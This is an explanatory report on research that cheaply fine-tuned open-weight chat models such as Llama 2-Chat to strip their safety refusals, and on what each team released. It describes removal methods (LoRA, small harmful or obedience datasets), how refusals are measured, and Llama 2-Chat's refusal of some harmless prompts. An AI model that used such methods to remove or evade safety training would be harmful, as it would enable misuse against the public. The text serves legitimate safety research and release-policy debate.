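# Studies that removed safety training from open language models, and whether their authors released the results

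## Safety training, open weights and what a research team can release

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what text the model produces. Before publishing a chat model in this form, a developer may put it through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for scam emails or malicious code. From 2023 onward, several research teams showed that anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals for a few hundred dollars or less. Each team then had a stripped model, meaning one whose refusals researchers have removed for a study, and had to decide what to publish. Some teams withheld the model, the data and the method, while others published some or all of them.

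### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Several of the early studies used Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's own account of the models, is detailed enough to show where their refusals come from.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 million hours of processor time on specialised chips for the 70-billion-parameter version. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to decline requests. Meta chose not to remove toxic material from the text, and a classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. Touvron and colleagues explain that a model trained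 on hate speech may be easier to turn into a hate-speech detector, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups.

Meta then turned the base model into an assistant using 27,540 written examples and more than a million human comparisons between pairs of answers. The safety training had three steps. First, annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw out unsafe answers, along with safe answers, and Meta trained the model on the pairs. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote hostile prompts, read several of the model's answers to each and picked the safest. Meta used those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then trained the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers. In the last step, context distillation, Meta put a sentence such as "You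 are a safe and responsible assistant" before hostile prompts, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the sentence.

In one of Meta's own examples, an early version of the model wrote a scam email requesting $10,000 when asked for one, with a story about a robbery abroad. The final version declined and called the request unethical. All three steps change which answer the model is likely to give, but none is meant to erase what it learned in pretraining. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) wrote in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they knew of no technique that provably removes unsafe capabilities from a language model without compromising the model itself.

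Refusal training also made Llama 2-Chat turn down harmless requests, and it turned down more of them as Meta added safety data. These refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but far more common on 210 prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

To test the result, Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, try to provoke bad answers, and human raters judged responses to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts. These tests measured what a user could get by typing prompts. Lermen and colleagues point out that Meta's paper does not discuss a user who fine-tunes the published weights to undo the safety training. Meta held back one model, the 34-billion-parameter version, because it had not had time to test it enough. It also published the base models, which had no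 safety training, and advised anyone deploying them to add protections first.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can protect a model in several places. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) distinguish model-level defences, which training builds into the weights, from system-level defences, which are added outside the model. System-level filters on inputs and outputs are the most widely used defence in commercial products. Because customers reach the model through the company's servers, the company can also check who they are, watch for abuse and close accounts. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages, so that the failure of one does less damage.

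Publishing a model's weights removes most of these layers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight releases, lists five properties that set downloadable models apart, drawn from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: more people can use them, users can customise them more, they run on the user's own machine, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with closed models, which a developer can patch or take off the market if they turn out to be hazardous. A developer can ship a filter with open weights, but someone running a private copy can leave the filter off.

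Some indirect monitoring remains possible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers study abuse of comparable closed systems, track publicly hosted modified versions, and share early warnings, though it acknowledges that these techniques do not close the visibility gap. Trained refusals are therefore the main safeguard included in the download, and users can change the file that contains them.

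It is harder to say how much protection this removes. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, wrote in its report on open model weights that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work is limited, and that the safeguards available to closed models might give significant extra protection. Closed systems can also be breached. According to the International AI Safety Report, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time.

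### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) describes the new weights as the old weights plus a change, and fine-tuning as the search for a change that makes the model do the new task well. Much of safety training is itself fine-tuning, so a later round with different examples can change the weights again, including in ways that make the model refuse less.

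Ordinary fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, because the computer has to hold and update every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this burden. The version that Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights. For a chosen table of weights W, it trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA, so BA contains the entire change.

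*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, where B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. The table holds 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. LoRA restricts the form the change can take, but Hu and colleagues found that it matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried. They adapted only some of the tables in each layer, so the reduction for a whole model was even larger. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the file that stored a fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

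That small file is a LoRA adapter, a set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. It works only with the full model, which would be a serious obstacle if the model were closed. But everyone already has access to an open-weight model, and Volkov notes that an attacker could distribute an adapter of under 100 megabytes for others to attach to their own copy of Llama 3. For misuse, publishing an adapter is therefore nearly equivalent to publishing the stripped model.

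Small teams could remove safety training because it took little computing power or money. Pretraining the largest Llama 2 model took 1.7 million processor-hours, but Lermen and colleagues removed its refusals with one processor and less than $200.

### What a refusal rate measures

To show that safety training has been removed, a team sends the model a list of harmful requests and measures the refusal rate, which is the share it declines. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complied with.

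AdvBench, the most cited list, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful instructions and counts any reasonable attempt to carry one out as a success. Later researchers used a set of 520. Its quality is uneven. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 are versions of the same request, for instructions to make a bomb. Lermen and colleagues thought AdvBench too limited and wrote their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 questions in seven categories of misuse and another 103 on copyright. They wrote seed questions by hand and had GPT-4 generate variations. HarmBench is broader and more standardised. It has 510 behaviours, 110 of them involving images, in seven subject categories, and a classifier trained to judge the answers.

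How answers are judged matters as much as which questions are asked. The simplest method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request" and counts everything else as compliance, including nonsense. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length can shift these scores by up to 30%. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 for how far they met the harmful request. On average, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the people did, while HarmBench's classifier scored them only 0.01 higher.

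Even a good classifier may be answering a narrower question than the reader supposes. HarmBench deliberately counts a clear attempt as a success even if the content is wrong, so that a program for secretly recording keystrokes counts whether or not the code works. This is a sensible way to test safety training, because it keeps a model's willingness apart from its skill. It cannot tell anyone how much the answer would help a criminal. The measure that Souly and colleagues propose brings skill back in:

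score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

The choice of judge can halve the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to the smallest Llama 2-Chat model. With one answer per request, phrase matching found no successes. With 100 answers per request, where a request counted as a success if any answer passed, phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%. A second model, which scored the same test for specific and convincing content, gave 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and nobody had checked the second model's accuracy against human ratings, so neither figure is a reliable measure of harm.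 The experiment does suggest that the original model had a strong tendency to refuse such requests but no fixed rule against answering them.

A benchmark may also include requests for things that are easy to find elsewhere. One of HarmBench's creators picked 20 AdvBench requests at random and spent ten minutes on a search engine, which was enough to meet half of them.

These problems may be smaller for stripped models than for jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to avoid refusals. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. But they also tested Dolphin, an uncensored variant of the open-weight model Mixtral. Community developers release such variants with refusals removed or left out. Dolphin often gave high-quality harmful answers. A stripped model that rarely refuses can therefore still give competent help, but only a separate test of ability can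 show whether it does.

### What a team can release or hold back

A research team can make a separate release decision for each item a study of this kind produces. NTIA observes that a model can be open at one stage of development and closed at another, for instance when someone customises an open base model and keeps the result private. Intermediate arrangements include gated access, in which a team releases an item only to applicants it approves.

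Lermen and colleagues distinguished two risks: direct misuse, in which someone obtains the researchers' own model with its safety training removed and does harm with it, and misuse via replication, in which someone uses the publication to build a similar model and does harm with that. These terms also fit the later cases.

| Item | Direct misuse | Misuse via replication |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the stripped model | High: the model is ready to run | Secondary: a person with the weights has no need to rebuild them |
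| LoRA adapter | High wherever the original model is public | Secondary, for the same reason |
| Training data | None unless the examples are themselves dangerous | High: the data can be reused on other models |
| Description of the method | None | Depends on how exact it is |
| Code | None without a model to run it on | High if it carries out the removal, low if it only scores answers |
| Test prompts | Very low | Low: they help someone check a finished model |
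| Sample outputs | Depends on what the answers contain | Low: they show that the removal worked |

The lower rows leave room for judgement. If a team publishes no outputs, readers cannot check its central claim, but some outputs can be hazardous in themselves. Souly and colleagues therefore chose test questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so that other researchers could print a model's replies without revealing anything hard to find. HarmBench removes potentially harmful details from the background documents that accompany some of its prompts.

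The method is harder to withhold than the table suggests. Even if a paper reports only that cheap fine-tuning removed a model's refusals, a competent reader can tell what kind of technique to try. Withholding the exact recipe adds less to that reader's work as standard tools improve, but withholding the weights keeps that particular model out of circulation unless someone leaks or steals them.

Whether either precaution prevents harm depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without it. NTIA applies the same idea to open-weight models as a whole, comparing their risks with those of closed models and other existing technologies.

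## BadLlama and the Llama 2-Chat 70B study (2023): weights, data and method withheld

In two papers posted on 31 October 2023, a small group of researchers reported that it had removed the refusals from several sizes of Llama 2-Chat and would not release the resulting models. *BadLlama*, by Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), covered the 13-billion-parameter model. The second paper, by Lermen and colleagues, extended the work to the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and was revised in May 2024. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish co-wrote both papers, and Gade led the first.

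The project began in the summer 2023 round of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Ladish, of Palisade Research, was the mentor. *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), posted on 12 October, gave the first public account of BadLlama. A companion post on the larger model, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish.

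In the first post, the authors said they did the work to make a case against publishing model weights and to test safety training more strictly. Gade explained the second aim in a comment. A model that declines to explain how to make a bomb may be unable to, or it may be able to but refuse. A tester can find out which by removing the refusals before measuring the model's abilities.

### BadLlama and a public uncensored model

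Gade and colleagues first put the cost of removing the refusals at about $160. In the paper, they put it at less than $200, at $1.50 per hour for a rented processor. At that rate, the 368,640 processor-hours Meta used to pretrain the 13-billion-parameter model would have cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times as much.

It is unclear how Gade and colleagues trained BadLlama, because they withheld the method and the available descriptions differ slightly. They wrote that the training cost less than $200 even without techniques such as LoRA, which suggests they used ordinary fine-tuning. But a footnote to the companion post uses the name Bad Llama for a family of five models, three of which the team made with LoRA. Volkov, who later repeated the exercise on Llama 3, described the original as taking "tens of GPU-hours and $200", although $200 would buy 133 GPU-hours at the price given in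 the paper.

The paper compares the original Llama 2-Chat, BadLlama and WizardLM-uncensored, all with 13 billion parameters. WizardLM-uncensored is a public model that was then the top-ranked uncensored variant of Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The first test used the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. The table gives each model's refusal rate with one, two or three attempts at an instruction.

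| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

On the first attempt, BadLlama refused 11 instructions, WizardLM-uncensored 69 and the original model 515. Extra attempts barely changed the original model's behaviour, but after three attempts WizardLM-uncensored had the same refusal rate as BadLlama after one. A user could therefore get past most of WizardLM-uncensored's remaining refusals by retrying.

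These figures come from phrase matching, and Gade and colleagues acknowledged that they had not evaluated the AdvBench answers rigorously. AdvBench also had little on large-scale harms, so they put more effort into a second test, using the 783 questions of RefusalBench. Three contractors judged whether each answer was a refusal, without knowing which model had written it. They disagreed in 3% of cases, which the authors settled.

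Llama 2-Chat refused almost everything in this test too. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60% to 80% of the instructions, depending on the category. BadLlama followed about 99.5% in most categories; the exception was hate speech, at 90%.

A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, by answering a slightly different, milder question. To catch these deflections, the authors asked one person to rate every answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). On average, WizardLM-uncensored scored around the middle of this scale and BadLlama between the middle and the top. BadLlama averaged higher in all seven categories. When a contractor instead ranked the three models' answers to each question, BadLlama did best in every category except hate speech.

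The helpfulness scores are weaker evidence than the refusal counts, because one person judged them and the paper does not say whether the ranking was blind. They still suggest that BadLlama was better at harmful tasks than the best-known public alternative of its size, and that the gap was larger than AdvBench alone would show for a user willing to try three times.

That margin may have come from the models' different starting points. Gade noted that WizardLM-uncensored's developers had started from Meta's base model, whereas his team had started from the chat model, which Meta had already trained extensively to be helpful. He found BadLlama more pleasant and useful to talk to. But the two models also differed in their training data and in who had trained them, so the comparison cannot show which difference produced the margin.

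BadLlama kept most of Llama 2-Chat's general ability. It did slightly worse on most of eight common performance benchmarks and slightly better on one. The authors had not tried to prevent the losses, and wrote in the first post that further training could probably recover them.

### The 70-billion-parameter model

Lermen and colleagues named their general technique, a quantised form of LoRA, which stores the frozen original weights at lower precision to save memory. Their budget of less than $200 covered renting a single processor and generating the training data. They applied the same approach to the two smaller Llama 2-Chat models and to Mixtral.

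On AdvBench, the stripped 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of 520 instructions. To test whether fine-tuning achieved more than prompting could, the researchers also tried a simple jailbreak on the original models, which still refused between 35% and 55% of the instructions. The stripped 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models refused none when given the same prompts.

On RefusalBench, the original model refused 744 of 783 questions (95%), and the stripped model refused 5 (0.6%), with no more than two in any category. A person also read all of the stripped model's answers, and the researchers reported the higher of the human and automatic counts. This guarded against the most obvious error of phrase matching, which is missing refusals that use unusual wording.

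The figure for the original model is less certain. In the companion post, the team reported 618 refusals (78.9%) for Llama 2-Chat and 3 for its own model on the same 783 questions. The revised paper does not explain why the Llama 2-Chat count rose by 126. Both versions show a very large drop in refusals, so the discrepancy matters more for comparing models with RefusalBench than for the claim that the refusals had gone.

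The seven main categories were also a fairly easy test for the stripped model, because its training data covered them. After training, Lermen and colleagues added another category, copyright, which they describe as the only one outside that data. Including its 103 questions raised the stripped model's refusal rate from 0.6% to 1.9%, which implies that it refused about a dozen of them. Refusals therefore fell even for a kind of request that the training had not covered, though not quite as far. But the copyright questions were much milder than the others, so they are weak evidence of how the model would treat an unfamiliar and dangerous request.

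The team checked for damage to general ability with two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The stripped model scored 0.63 on MMLU against 0.62 for the original, and 0.83 on HellaSwag against 0.82. Mixtral lost less than one percentage point on each. These differences are probably too small to count as gains or losses. They indicate that the model kept its knowledge, but multiple-choice scores do not measure how well it writes a convincing fraudulent email or a working program.

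In the companion post, the authors wrote that, in their experience, the larger models stripped of safety training gave more relevant and better-reasoned answers to harmful requests than the smaller ones. They did not test this with human ratings like those used for BadLlama, or compare their largest model with any public uncensored variant.

### What the researchers withheld

| Item | BadLlama | 70B study |
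|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld |
| Method | Withheld | General technique named, exact method withheld |
| RefusalBench questions | Described, with no offer to share them | Available on request |
| Cost and test results | Published | Published |
| Sample answers | A selection published | A selection published |

The only reason Gade and colleagues gave in the BadLlama paper for withholding the weights, data and method was that other people might misuse the work. Gade explained further in a comment on the first post that he had tried to disclose only that someone could remove the refusals and how much that cost. At first he had planned to leave out the cost and publish a few sample answers, but he added it because he thought it made the argument much stronger while revealing little about the method.

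Lermen and colleagues explained their decision more systematically, distinguishing direct misuse from misuse via replication. They kept the weights private to limit direct misuse, and followed what they called standard security practices to make the model harder to steal. They also withheld the dataset and the exact method to hinder replication.

Withholding the model also meant securing it, because a model on a researcher's rented computer can leak, and a thief could copy a LoRA adapter quickly. The paper does not list the precautions, so readers cannot judge how much protection they gave.

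In the companion post, the authors also argue that the harm from a leak would depend on what comparable models the public could already get, a point the paper leaves out. During their research, other people had released versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any task, including malicious ones. The authors found that these models refused slightly more often than their own but still gave harmful answers to most of the prompts they tried. They concluded that the risk of direct misuse was low, given the availability of these models and the precautions they had taken with their own.

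### How well the precautions held together

Withholding the method gave only partial protection, because the 70B paper names LoRA in its title and gives the number of processors and the budget in its abstract. A competent engineer would have lacked only suitable data and working settings. In the companion post, the authors wrote that the basic concept, the cost and the results were enough to make their point, and acknowledged that they might inspire others to try the same thing.

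Two readers of the post said they had already found the same weakness in their own fine-tuning projects, without having seen the withheld details. Yang and colleagues, in *Shadow Alignment*, and Qi and colleagues had also published similar results earlier in October, along with their methods. The readers' claims are unverified, but together with the papers they suggest that the method was not hard to find. The details that the Llama 2-Chat researchers withheld were probably most useful to people without the skill to work them out, who could more easily download a finished uncensored model.

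Sharing RefusalBench on request fits better with the rest of the policy, because it contains only questions, without the answers a training set would need. One reader asked the team to publish the list, arguing that other safety researchers needed something better than AdvBench, which the team had criticised. This was a strong argument, because if the questions were safe enough to send to people who asked, there was little benefit in not posting them, although handling requests does let the researchers see who wants the list.

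The team was less consistent about access to the model. According to the companion post, they had decided not to release the weights publicly or share them privately with anyone outside their research group. In the comments, a reader suggested testing how the adapter behaved on questions that the original model would have refused. A reply, apparently from a member of the team, asked whether the reader had a background in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and offered access. This amounts to informal gated access, with one researcher deciding who can use the model. The discussion does not show whether the reader accepted. In the revised paper, Lermen and colleagues wrote only that they had not released the weights publicly, which leaves room for private sharing.

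Because the BadLlama team withheld its data, readers also could not check how closely the training examples resembled the test questions. This matters for BadLlama's lead over WizardLM-uncensored, because the team wrote RefusalBench and may have trained its model on similar requests. An outsider with the benchmark could repeat the test on WizardLM-uncensored, which was public, but not on BadLlama. Volkov later listed standard benchmarks and reproducible evaluations among the improvements in his follow-up.

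Other researchers took the result seriously despite the omissions. Lermen and colleagues gave a talk on the 70B study at a 2024 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and the MATS programme's page for the study lists 173 citations. This supports their judgement that they could make the point without publishing the method.

Gade and colleagues' reasoning about public alternatives is harder to reconcile with their measurements. They recorded that developers had already released unguarded versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and of Vicuna and Falcon, two other model families. If those models were nearly as good as the researchers' own, withholding the weights prevented little harm. But BadLlama, at 13 billion parameters, was rated noticeably better than the public model of the same size, which gave the researchers some reason to think that its weights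 would add to what was available. They had no such measurement at 70 billion parameters.

### The case against Meta's release

Gade and colleagues mainly wanted to influence decisions about future models, rather than expose a defect in Llama 2-Chat. They argued that publishing a model's weights gives the results of expensive pretraining to anyone with $200 and some skill. They concluded that safety fine-tuning does not prevent misuse once the weights are public, and urged developers to assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before releasing it.

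Lermen and colleagues added that a release cannot be undone. They acknowledged that public weights make some research possible, including work on how models represent information, and that the models available at the time had limited scope for misuse. They were concerned that later models would be much more capable in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

In the companion post, the authors encouraged Meta to reconsider its policy of publishing powerful models, and judged that future releases of weights would do more harm than good. They also warned that releasing a sufficiently powerful model whose safety controls anyone could remove would almost guarantee an existential catastrophe. The paper omits that judgment and the warning, and recommends only that developers evaluate the risks of fine-tuning before releasing weights.

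The experiments support the recommendation better than the verdict. They show that a cheap procedure removed the refusals and left general ability largely intact. Deciding whether to publish weights at all also requires estimating how much harm the models would enable and how much good they would do, and neither study measured these. Gade and colleagues said they did not know the full extent of the harm Llama 2 could cause, but they expected the worst uses to involve deception, harassment and disinformation.

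### Objections from readers

One reader of the first post objected that the study unfairly blamed Meta for failing at something the company had not tried to do. The reader argued that Meta wanted to give ordinary users a chat model that behaved well as supplied, and to let technical users change it as they pleased. Meta had also published the base models, which had no safety training. The reader thought the researchers should have argued directly that Meta ought to protect against deliberate modification.

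Gade replied that Meta plainly cared about safety, since it had held back the 34-billion-parameter model. He said his main point was that the guardrails could be removed cheaply, and that Meta and others should consider this when deciding what to release. He had expected the attempt to succeed to some degree but had not known what resources it would take.

The reader was not persuaded, and had the stronger argument about what Meta intended. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it lacked time to test it, which is consistent with a concern about how the model behaved as supplied, and its paper did not discuss users who fine-tune the weights. Gade accepted the distinction and said he wanted more people to notice it, especially those without a technical background. Someone who reads that a company has tested a model extensively for safety may well assume the tests covered what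 happens after a user alters it.

Gade and colleagues had expected Meta to publish only the chat models, and changed their approach when it published the base models too. Anyone could now build an assistant without safeguards from a base model, with no safety training to remove. The researchers argued that such assistants were less helpful than one made from the chat model, and Gade promised human ratings to test this. The ratings in the BadLlama paper support the claim, though other differences between the two models may have affected them.

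One of the two readers who had found the same weakness objected to publishing at all. This reader had kept quiet about the weakness, believing that nobody should draw attention to a safety problem without offering a solution, and voted against both posts for describing the mechanics at length. The other reader's team planned to take its results privately to politicians and ask for a law against including highly dangerous technical information in training data.

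One of the 70B study's authors replied that he had asked a good number of people whether publication would add to the danger, and that someone had to demonstrate the weakness before anyone could fix it. He pointed to early work on models that stop working if someone retrains them for harm, but doubted that it would carry over to large chat models. Private disclosure works best when the recipient can repair the fault before others exploit it. Llama 2-Chat was already on many people's computers, where Meta could not alter it, so withholding the finding could not have led to a repair. It might have kept a useful hint from less skilled people, while also leaving those deciding about the next release without the evidence.

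Another reader agreed that publishing weights was reckless but asked how much a model without safety training added, since a criminal could often get malicious code from an ordinary commercial chatbot by inventing an innocent purpose. The author replied that jailbreaks were unreliable and could distort the request, and that some requests had no plausible innocent version. Companies could also improve a hosted chatbot's defences, whereas a user could always fine-tune an open model again. The reader accepted this for some weapons questions but saw less benefit for hate speech, which nobody needs a language model to write.

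The most sceptical reader argued that stripping a model achieved no more than a well-known jailbreak, and that current models could only repeat what a search engine would find more easily. The first claim conflicts with the test in the 70B paper, where the original models resisted a simple jailbreak on at least a third of the instructions and two of the stripped models refused none. Neither study tested the second claim. The contractors judged whether BadLlama's answers looked helpful, but nobody compared what one group of people could do with the model and another could do with a search engine.

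## Shadow Alignment and Qi et al. (2023): the method published

In the first week of October 2023, before the BadLlama team published its paper without a method, two other teams posted papers explaining in detail how to get a similar result. The Shadow Alignment team, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, supported open-weight models and wanted to make them harder to misuse. Qi et al., from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford, were studying the risks of letting customers fine-tune a company's models. In November, a third team removed the refusals from GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps private.

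### Eight models and 100 examples

In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 harmful questions with answers, which they said took about one hour on one processor. They used commercial language models to write the questions and answers, and checked them by hand. Like Gade, they started from chat models because base models follow instructions poorly.

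The main test had 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects that the researchers had kept out of the training data. They measured the violation rate, the share of questions a model answered when it should have refused. People checked the responses that an automatic filter could not classify, because some models began with a refusal and then answered anyway. The table also gives each model's average score on six tests of general ability, including mathematics, reasoning and reading.

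| Model | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
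| Vicuna 13B | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

The models began with quite different levels of protection and ended with almost none, so the weakness probably did not come from something peculiar to Meta's training. The two Llama 2-Chat studies could not rule out that explanation as convincingly.

Average ability barely changed, though some individual scores changed more. The smaller Baichuan model gained about eight points on reasoning and lost about six on common sense. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have suppressed some abilities and that the new training restored them. They did not test this, and scores can shift after fine-tuning for other reasons.

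Two people rated the answers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama model with its safety training removed and put 76% of them in the most harmful of five categories. As with the BadLlama ratings, nobody checked whether the instructions in the answers would work.

The effect also extended beyond the training data, which contained only single questions in English. When the researchers translated the test questions, the same stripped model answered 98.5% of them in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original model had answered none of the English questions but about 19% of the translated ones, so its safety training was already weaker in other languages.

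### What Yang and colleagues published

In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues accept that spreading the method carries "a notable risk of potential misuse". They argue that open discussion is still necessary because it draws attention to the problem and encourages people to work on preventing it. They add that malicious users could exploit the technique in secret if researchers kept quiet.

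The same statement supports the open release of language models. Gade and colleagues had a very similar result but drew almost the opposite lesson, arguing against publishing weights. Yang and colleagues wanted developers to protect open models better, and suggested filtering harmful text out of the training data, training models to resist this kind of attack, and building "self-destructing" models that stop working if someone retrains them for harm. They did not test any of these ideas.

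The paper describes the training settings and the procedure for producing the data, so a competent reader could repeat the work. It also includes long sample answers, among them a four-turn conversation about planning a murder, under a warning about harmful language.

The 100 examples, the code and the stripped models seem to have stayed private. The paper links to none of them, and there is no sign of a later release. Yang and colleagues do not describe this as a precaution, so it is unclear whether they decided to withhold the models or simply never shared them. Keeping the models private prevented direct misuse, but the paper explains how to make more examples, so keeping the data private did little to prevent replication.

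"Shadow Alignment" does not mention warning the five developers. Two members of the team worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had made InternLM, so the laboratory may have known about the work.

### Losing safety by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared an open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, with a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had recently started letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. A customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains a private copy on its own computers, and the customer can then send prompts to the copy but doesn't receive its weights.

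The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. This is stricter than counting refusals because a vague or half-hearted answer does not score 5.

Qi et al. (2023) tried three kinds of training data. The first was openly harmful examples, and the second was ten harmless-looking conversations that taught the model to put obedience first. The third came from Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful or to teach them to work with images.

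| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

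The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt for each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama 2-Chat in the same way took only five updates to the weights, and Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively superficial changes to a model.

The ordinary datasets did much less damage, but the result matters because nobody using them would be trying to remove refusals. A company that fine-tuned a model as a school tutor could unknowingly make it less safe. The paper suggests that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to decline. The loss was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories.

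This would also have made the weakness harder to keep secret. Developers often fine-tune chat models for ordinary reasons, and anyone who then tested the result on harmful prompts could notice that it refused less. The two LessWrong readers who said they had found the problem in their own projects were probably not unusual.

Qi and colleagues acknowledged that their harm scores do not measure how serious or practical the harm would be. Judging that would take experts in each subject.

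### Deciding item by item

Qi and colleagues described their method in full and promised to release the code. It is now public on the team's GitHub page, LLM-Tuning-Safety. They argued that the code would not make the attack much more accessible, since normal fine-tuning could already damage a model's safety. This argument is fairly convincing, because without the harmful examples the code adds little to what standard training tools can do.

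Qi et al. published their method but withheld their test questions and the models' answers, because they thought releasing them could make harmful behaviour easier to find and use. Some of the questions asked for real websites and step-by-step instructions, and the altered models replied with links that might have led to real malicious sites. So that others could check the work, they also reported results on AdvBench, which was already public.

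Qi and colleagues later offered the questions, without the answers, through gated access on Hugging Face. Applicants give their contact details and accept a licence. The researchers review each request by hand and may approve only selected institutions. Lermen and colleagues handled RefusalBench in a similar but less formal way. Qi and colleagues also had a stronger case for restricting access, because they had a specific reason to think their questions drew out dangerous answers.

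Qi et al.'s treatment of the training data is harder to defend. They withheld the openly harmful examples because the content was highly offensive, while noting that others could easily assemble a similar set. But they printed all ten obedience examples in an appendix. These contained nothing offensive, yet training on them removed most of the refusals from both models, and none of the filters the team tried detected them. They would have been more useful than the withheld examples to someone trying to get past a company's checks. The team seems to have decided what to withhold by how unpleasant it was to read, which is a poor guide to how much it would help an attacker.

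Qi and colleagues did not release the weights of their altered Llama 2-Chat or discuss them in their ethics statement.

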